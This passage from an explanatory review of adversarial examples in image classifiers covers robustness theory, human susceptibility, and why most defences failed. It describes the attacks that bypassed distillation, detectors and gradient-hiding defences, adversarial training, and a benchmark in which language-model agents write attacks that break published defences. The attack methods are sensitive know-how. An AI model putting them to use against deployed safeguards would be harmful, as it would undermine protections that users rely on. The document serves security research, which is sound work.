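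Natural images seem to be concentrated in this way, but the sets of inputs that networks assign to each class are much less so. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimated the dimension of these sets. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, it was about 150 or 250, depending on the method, compared with 24 or 10 for natural images. Networks with lower-dimensional sets tended to be more robust, but this correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

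### Networks with random weights

Other theorems make assumptions about the network instead of the data. Before training, a network's weights are random. For a linear classifier with *d* random weights of standard deviation 1, the score of an input *x* typically has size about ‖x‖, and its gradient has length about √d. A perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d is therefore enough to change the sign of the score. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, that is about 0.26% of ‖x‖.

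*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) describes how theorists extended this result to deep networks. A 2020 theorem covered ReLU networks of fixed depth in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer and each layer is narrower than the one before. A 2021 paper relaxed the restriction on width, and a 2023 paper removed it. Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they use the same weights at every position in an image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that they also have adversarial examples, but the proof allowed larger input changes than necessary and gave no method for finding the examples.

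In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where *d* is now the total number of input values. This is essentially the smallest possible distance. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the predicted class with at least 95% probability over the choice of weights. The ‖x‖/√d bound also requires most input values to be clearly different from zero.

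The network must have two output classes, a fixed number of layers and independent, normally distributed weights at a standard scale. The number of channels (the values computed at each position) must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

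The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The output is at most *a* in size, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Suppose *a* is 1 and C is 0.5. The attacker can then follow the gradient for a distance of 4, changing the output by at least 0.33 per unit. The total change of at least 1.33 is enough to reverse the sign of an output no larger than 1 in size.

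This theorem describes how the distance scales, but its constants are too large to guarantee anything for real pictures. For a three-layer network with a common smooth version of ReLU, the proof guarantees a gradient length of only about 0.00002. If the output is 1, the guaranteed distance is over 100,000, while a 224 × 224 photograph with values up to 1 has a length of at most 388. Actual gradients may be much larger than this minimum.

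The theorem also doesn't settle whether trained networks must have adversarial examples. An untrained network hasn't learned any classes, so a change in its output isn't a mistake in the usual sense. The proof relies on the weights being independent, but training makes them depend on the data and on each other. Training could remove the weakness, as it did for the quadratic network on the two spheres, or preserve it, as it does in the shallow networks discussed in the previous section.

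### What does robustness cost?

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two classes whose values are normally distributed around opposite averages. In their model, one labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

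Suppose a picture has 10,000 values. Each value averages +1 or −1 in cat pictures, following a fixed pattern, and dog pictures have the opposite pattern. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern in any single value. A classifier that uses one cat picture as its weights gives new cat pictures a score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so it is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker who changes each value by 0.5 in the worst direction lowers the score by about 20,000. If the classifier averages 25 labelled pictures instead, the noise in its weights is five times smaller, and the same attack lowers the score by about 5,800.

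Robustness may also require a larger network. About *m* parameters can be enough to fit *m* training examples. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting them smoothly, so that small changes to the input have little effect on the output, takes about *mn* parameters when each input has *n* values. With *p* parameters, the output's steepest slope is at least on the order of √(mn/p). For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, *mn* is about 154 million, so a network with 50,000 parameters would have a steepest slope at least on the order of 55. The theorem assumes that the labels are noisy, that the network fits them closely, and that the inputs have a concentration property similar to the sphere's. Real pictures vary in fewer ways than they have values, so they may need fewer parameters. Size is necessary under these assumptions but doesn't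 guarantee robustness.

Finding a robust classifier may take too much computation even when data are plentiful. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, constructed a task for which a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. An ordinary accurate classifier is easy to learn for this task, but an algorithm that can only query approximate averages over the data, as many standard algorithms do, would need an impractical number of queries to find a robust one. The proof applies to an artificial task, and nobody has shown that robust classifiers for photographs are similarly hard to learn.

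*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where robustness must reduce ordinary accuracy. One strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. If there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that averages them is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

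An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses all their averages, which makes this classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this task any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy against such an attacker.

This trade-off depends on overlapping classes, but the classes in standard image sets appear to be separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between pictures with different labels. The closest such training pictures in CIFAR-10 were about 0.21 apart, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. In the other datasets they examined, the classes were also more than twice the usual budget apart.

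If classes are at least 0.21 apart, an attacker who changes each value by at most 0.031 can't move a picture even halfway to another class. A rule that gives every input the label of the nearest correctly labelled picture would be both accurate and robust on these datasets. But this rule needs the correct labels of the test pictures too, and comparing raw pixels is a poor way to classify new photographs, so the result doesn't show how to learn an accurate and robust classifier. Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost in practice to training methods that generalise poorly or don't make networks smooth enough near the data.

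### Do people have adversarial examples?

Human vision seems to show that accurate and robust classification is possible. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to people too. If people do still classify images correctly after small changes, then a smooth generator with very many random inputs can't be a correct model of natural images.

People are not completely immune, however. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations on ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates early processing in the eye. The perturbations could change each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough to notice on a screen. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two classes,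 such as cat and dog.

People shown the images briefly made more mistakes with adversarial perturbations than with the same perturbations turned upside down, so the loss of picture quality alone doesn't explain the effect. When neither option was correct, the perturbations made them more likely to choose the attacker's target. But people were still much harder to fool than undefended networks, and the short viewing time may have prevented them from correcting a first impression.

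Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed participants two versions of the same picture, such as a vase of flowers, each altered towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. People are therefore sensitive to the perturbations, but a slight preference between two pictures of a vase is a much weaker effect than mistaking a vase for a cat.

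Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*, found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks often changed how people categorised pictures, and could steer them towards a chosen category, while perturbations of the same L2 size computed on ordinary networks had little effect. This may be because adversarially trained networks rely on features closer to those people use, so their perturbations alter what a picture appears to show. Human judgement defines the true class, so if most people see a different object, the true class may no longer be the same.

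All three experiments are transfer attacks, because nobody can compute the input gradient of a human brain. They may therefore underestimate how vulnerable people would be to an attacker with white-box access.

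## Why have most proposed defences failed?

A defended model has to classify every permitted input correctly, because an attacker needs only one mistake. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack proves that a defence fails, whereas its designer must show that no attack can succeed. The attacker also moves second, after the defender has chosen and deployed a model, and can study that model and design an attack for it.

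A defence has to work on every permitted version of a picture. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, so a single picture can have up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. No test can try more than a negligible share of them.

Preventing one particular error is not much easier than preventing all of them. Suppose the owner of the four-pixel classifier only wants to stop attackers from getting the cat picture labelled "bird". An attacker must raise pixel 2 relative to pixel 3 by more than 0.4, and pixel 1 relative to pixel 4 by more than 0.2. Each change can be split between the two pixels in countless ways, so blocking one altered picture leaves the others available. The owner still has to check as many pictures as if every wrong label mattered.

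With a budget of 0.21, the classifier labels about one permitted picture in 6,400 "bird". A test with 1,000 random permitted pictures would miss all of them about 86% of the time. A gradient-based attack would find one easily, because this classifier's gradients lead towards them. Many published defences spoiled the gradients, which made this kind of attack fail without removing any wrong answers.

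### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a second network on a first network's output probabilities instead of on plain labels. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature. The designer removes this division after training, so the deployed network's logits are very large. On one network, the method cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to a 10³⁰-fold reduction in the gradients.

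As with the four-pixel classifier, larger logits shrink the gradient but don't move the decision boundary. An attack that relies on the gradient's size then barely changes the input, but an attacker can recover a usable gradient by dividing the logits by a large constant before the softmax.

Carlini and Wagner did essentially this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They reduced the inputs to the softmax and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The network then gave the wrong answer they had chosen for 96.4% of handwritten digits, with 4.7% of the pixels changed on average. Their later attack, which works on the logits, always succeeded on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method, including with adversarial examples made for another model, and proposes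 a variant.

### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving difficult, some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and bypassed all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker ignored the detector. Against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier and the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

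One detector was a second network trained to separate ordinary digits from adversarial ones. It was right 98% of the time when the attacker ignored it. To attack both networks together, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an additional class with the logit

(detector score + 1) × highest logit of the classifier,

where a positive detector score means "adversarial". If the classifier's highest logit is 8 and the detector's score is 0.5, the additional class gets 12 and wins. If the score is −0.5, it gets 4 and loses. An ordinary targeted attack on this combined classifier therefore finds a picture that gets the chosen label and also passes the detector. It succeeded every time, and the average L2 perturbation was 2.31, compared with 2.05 without the detector.

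Some detectors failed because the signs of attack they looked for were peculiar to the dataset. One relied on adversarial digits differing from ordinary ones in their last principal components, the directions in which the data vary least. In MNIST, these directions mostly involve border pixels, which are almost always black in ordinary digits but slightly brighter in adversarial ones. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and Carlini and Wagner found no such difference in CIFAR-10. Another detector measured how closely a picture's internal activations resembled those of training pictures from the same class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

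The choice of loss greatly affected how well an attack worked. When Carlini and Wagner used the same combined function against a detector that measures how much the network's answers vary when it randomly switches off units, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They found that the loss was hard to minimise because the detector used probabilities instead of logits, so they chose a different loss. If they had stopped at the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

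### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which arise in three ways:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values.
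- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** are too small or too large to use, often because the defence passes the input through a long chain of computations.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to overcome shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defence to get the output, but computes the gradient using a smooth substitute for the step that shatters it. If that step only cleans up the picture, so that its output is close to its input, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.

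Suppose the four-pixel classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. Very small changes to the cat picture, (0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5), then have no effect, so the true gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker instead uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded picture. A first step of 0.03 per pixel gives (0.57, 0.53, 0.57, 0.53), which rounds back to the original. The substitute gradient is therefore unchanged, and a second step gives (0.54, 0.56, 0.54, 0.56). This rounds to (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6), and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 98%.

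Attackers counter random defences by averaging the gradient over many random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence resized each photograph and added a border, both at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the full range of choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over those choices and made the classifier give their target class for every photograph, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the defence failed in all ten random runs.

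When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can use BPDA again or search only among inputs that the long computation leaves unchanged. For some of these defences, the table compares the accuracy under attack that their designers reported with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues found.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
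| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from patches of clean pictures | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the picture towards more probable ones) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

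Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, so adding thermometer encoding made the defence worse. The network with the encoding had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist stronger ones.

Athalye and colleagues report that they fully broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the other, Defense-GAN. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes all seven as circumvented, but Defense-GAN still classified 55% of attacked digits correctly. The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for them.

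They also list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' results. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another model. However, the absence of these signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case.

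### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing defences tested them against adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues weakened all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, using only existing techniques. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

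*The Odds are Odd*, one of the thirteen, is a detector based on the idea that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. It measures the lead of the predicted class's logit over each other class's, then adds random noise to the picture many times and calculates the average lead across the noisy copies. If the lead drops too far, the detector rejects the picture. The made-up figures below show this with a limit of 3.

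| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| Cat altered by PGD to get "dog" | 30 | 15 | 15 | Rejected |
| Cat altered as little as possible to get "dog" | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 | Rejected |
| Cat altered to match the logits of an ordinary dog | 8 | 6 | 2 | Accepted |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps raising the loss, so the classifier ends up unusually confident in the wrong answer, and noise then reduces that confidence. A minimal perturbation moves the picture just across the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes it back. The detector catches both, but an adversarial example need not produce excessive confidence or lie close to the boundary.

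Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose an ordinary picture x_t from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z(x′) is the list of logits for the altered picture. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. With the new objective, the attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the altered pictures, or 10% in a more expensive version that used ten kinds of noise. Averaging the objective over random noise brought detection down to 0%, lower than the false-alarm rate for ordinary pictures. The designers had also tried averaging over noise, but with the usual PGD objective, which still produced unusual confidence.

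Another of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, is designed to disrupt the gradient. In each layer, it keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can make the output jump. The designers reported that, combined with adversarial training, it kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. They had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with attacks transferred from separately trained networks, which are usually weaker than direct attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

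No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because an attacker must carefully adjust each one to the target defence.

### Why detection is almost as hard as classification

Detection sounds easier than classification, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the two tasks are closely linked. A detector is robust for a picture if it accepts the unaltered version with the right label and, for every version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust up to ε/2:

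1. Run the detector on the picture received. If it accepts the picture, output its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search within ε/2 for another picture that it accepts, and output that picture's label.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose an attacker has altered a cat picture by at most ε/2. The original cat is then within ε/2 of the altered picture, and the detector accepts it, so the classifier's search always finds a picture that the detector accepts. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered one and therefore at most ε from the original. Since the detector never accepts a wrong label within ε of the original, the answer must be "cat". The classifier is robust up to half the detector's distance because the attacker's change and the classifier's search can each use up ε/2. By a similar argument, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector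 that is robust up to ε, although this detector may reject more ordinary pictures.

The classifier is impractical because, for a deep network, step 2 requires finding an accepted picture in a space with thousands of dimensions, or proving that none exists, and no efficient method can do this in general. Tramèr uses the construction to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the construction gives a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier at the time, trained without additional data, reached about 79%.

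If their reported results were correct, 12 of 14 published detectors would imply a classifier far better than any known one. The reported accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that budget. An MNIST detector was reported to be robust to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. Most of these detectors hadn't been tested against adaptive attacks.

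The theorem doesn't prove that such claims are false, because unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts this, since evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computation. The best detectors with proofs also fit the pattern. One had a proved accuracy of 37% for input changes of up to 8/255, and the best comparable classifier had 39% for changes of up to 4/255. However, a detector can pass the check and still be unsafe. The claims for *The Odds are Odd* were modest enough to pass, but its detection rate fell to 0%.

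### A standard test

The failures led researchers to standardise their tests. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks and counts a picture as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

- APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy loss.
- A targeted APGD that tries several wrong classes and divides the difference between two logits by the spread among the highest ones. Multiplying all the logits by a constant, as defensive distillation in effect does, therefore makes no difference.
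- FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the boundary, as DeepFool does, but also pulls the picture back towards the original.
- Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradients.

AutoAttack has no settings for testers to choose, so they can't weaken it by accident. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and others launched the same year, uses AutoAttack with fixed datasets and budgets. Its rules require a model to generally have useful input gradients, give the same output each time, and classify pictures without running an optimisation loop. These rules exclude most defences of the kinds that Athalye and colleagues broke, because a fixed set of attacks can't test those defences reliably. RobustBench also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular model.

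A defence outside these rules still needs an attack designed for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Croce and colleagues (2022) examined nine defences that adapt at test time. Sabre, a defence that filters and reconstructs each picture, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Carlini broke it the same year by correcting one line of code, as described in *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*.

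### Can AI systems break defences?

In 2023 Carlini used a language model to help him break another published defence, AI-Guardian. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can break defences without human help. The researchers started with 612,495 papers and narrowed these to 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clear exercises for students.

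A model receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 pictures, and writes and runs its own attack. It breaks the defence if accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report these results:

| Attacker | Real research code | Student exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
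| Best combination of AI agents | 37% | 87% |

A model's failure to break a defence in this benchmark is weak evidence that the defence works. In the study's first version, from March 2025, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old release lacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code in that version, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, computed gradients for 22 and broke 11. When a defence hid its gradients, the model sometimes took steps in a useless direction and never found the right fix. Tramèr and colleagues had said that nobody could automate finding such fixes.

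A successful attack doesn't always prove that a defence is broken either, since Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings or in simplified form. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. Attempts already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

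## How much protection do adversarial training and certified defences give?

Adversarial training and certified defences have held up better than the defences in the previous section. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples computed against it as it trains. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, the best network that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list in *RobustBench* still classifies 73.71% of test pictures correctly under attack. That network is adversarially trained, and a better attack could lower its score. The best certified figure in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is 40.39%, which no attack can lower because it is proved.

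### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the first section. The minimum outside is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture. One training step goes as follows:

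1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Attack each picture with projected gradient descent (PGD), using the network's current weights.
3. Give each attacked picture its original label, and compute how the loss depends on each weight.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss.

The next batch needs new attacks, because the weights have changed.

One step of adversarial training is easy to follow in the four-pixel classifier. With a budget of 0.06, the attack turns the cat picture into (0.54, 0.56, 0.54, 0.56), and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 31%. Training on this altered picture with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.69 times each pixel's value to the matching cat weight and subtracts almost the same amount from the matching dog weight. The cat's lead over the dog on the original picture grows from 4 to about 5.7. The distance from that picture to the decision boundary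 grows from 0.05 to about 0.07, so a shift of 0.06 no longer changes the answer. Training on the original picture would have changed the weights only about 1/38 as much, because the classifier already gave "cat" a probability of 98%.

A dog picture at (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6) in the same batch would cancel nearly all of this gain. Shifts of 0.05 can turn either picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can protect both against shifts of 0.06. The distance between the classes in the data limits how much protection adversarial training can give.

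Step 3 treats the attacked picture as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues justify this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation. It implies that, for continuously differentiable functions, a weight change that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. PGD doesn't always find the worst perturbation, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee a robust network.

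RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an early leaderboard from late 2020, lists the adversarially trained network at 87.14% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 44.04% under attack at 8/255. An undefended network scored 94.78% and 0.00%. Athalye and colleagues had measured 47% under attack for adversarial training in 2018, so stronger attacks seem to have lowered its accuracy by only about three points.

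The main practical drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of an ordinary one. A rough count gives a similar figure. Suppose an ordinary training step takes 3 units of computation: 1 to run the network forwards, 1 to work back to the input, and 1 to compute the changes to the weights. Each attack step needs only the first two, so ten take 20 units. Learning from both the original and the attacked picture, as their method does, takes another 6, which brings the total to 26 units, or nearly nine times the ordinary step.

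### Why one-step training can collapse

Replacing PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would save most of this computation. By the same count, one attack step and one update on the attacked picture take 5 units. But FGSM tries only one point within the perturbation budget, and training lowers the loss only there. Training can do this by bending the decision boundary so that the gradient leads to a point the model classifies correctly, while other points within the budget still produce wrong answers.

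FGSM stepped over the "dog" region of the one-pixel classifier in the section on white-box attacks. If a network develops such regions while training against FGSM alone, it looks robust to its designer because FGSM no longer finds adversarial examples. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measured the damage on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy after training at each budget, both on unaltered pictures and under AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks.

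| Training attack | Ordinary, 4/255 | Under attack, 4/255 | Ordinary, 16/255 | Under attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.86% | 61.58% | 74.61% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random starting point | 86.58% | 54.85% | 69.20% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with stronger noise | 86.34% | 59.81% | 52.89% | 22.50% |
| The paper's own variant | 85.71% | 62.12% | 58.43% | 25.89% |

At 16/255, the two collapsed networks classified unaltered pictures better than the two that survived, so ordinary accuracy gives no warning.

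Whether a network collapses can also depend on chance. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a one-step method avoided collapse in only half its runs at 8/255. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On another strong set of attacks they scored 50.44%, against 50.51% for a network trained with a multi-step attack. At least on a small network, one-step training can therefore match multi-step training, which takes more computation. But four runs are weak evidence that the safeguard is reliable, because even if the risk of collapse were still one half, all four would avoid it one time in sixteen.

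### What TRADES changes

Plain adversarial training learns only from attacked pictures. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates two kinds of error: pictures that the network gets wrong anyway, and pictures that it gets right until someone attacks them. Its loss has a term for each:

loss(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the picture. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second list departs from the first and is zero when they are identical. The designer sets β, and a larger value puts more weight on giving the same answer for the original and the attacked picture.

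For the four-pixel cat, the loss on the original picture is 0.018. At a budget of 0.06, the divergence between the original probabilities (98.2% for cat) and the attacked ones (31%) is about 1.07. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is 5.4, nearly all of it from the divergence. Setting β to 0 would leave only ordinary training.

On the 2020 leaderboard, the TRADES network has an ordinary accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. Compared with the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture, its ordinary accuracy is about two points lower and its robust accuracy nine points higher. The comparison slightly favours TRADES, because its robust accuracy is for a budget of 0.031 instead of 8/255, which is slightly larger. Other training settings may also have contributed to the difference.

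### More pictures and more computing power

Later results agree with the theoretical finding that robust classifiers need more data than ordinary ones. All the networks in this table from Croce and colleagues use the WideResNet-70-16 design, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 training data | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training set | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
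| With extra real pictures | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With pictures from a generative model | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With pictures from a better generative model | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Extra data improved both kinds of accuracy. The first two networks come from the same paper, so the gain of almost nine points between them is the clearest evidence of this. Training methods also changed between 2020 and 2023, so better pictures may not explain all of the later gain.

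Bartoldson and colleagues then asked how far this could go. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They fitted the loss under attack with formulas such as

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both, and better pictures lower it. (The exponent β is unrelated to the β in TRADES.)

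The fit showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the number of pictures. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same computation, reached 71.59%, while the previous design with 267 million had reached 70.69%. A larger run with 300 million different generated pictures produced the current record of 73.71%.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their record run took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the trend by a factor of nearly a billion and can't be precise. It still suggests that scaling up current methods won't be enough to match people.

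Part of the gap comes from the test itself. Three members of the team correctly classified, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. If people would get all the other test pictures right, their overall score would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of these, most people made the same wrong choice as the network.

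Without the 727 invalid pictures, the network scores 79.49%. Three people from the research team are a very small sample, but the result gives reason for caution about the budget of 8/255. Changes of that size look like faint noise when the attack targets an undefended network, but to fool a robust network, an attack sometimes has to make the picture look like a different animal.

### The current leaderboard

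These are the highest robust accuracies that Croce and colleagues list, with each network's ordinary accuracy. The undefended networks they list for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet all score 0.00% under attack.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
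| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

As of July 2026, the newest models on the leaderboard dated from 2024 (Bunzel, *VanillaBench*, 2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first for CIFAR-10. The record has therefore stood for about two years, though this may be partly because fewer models were submitted.

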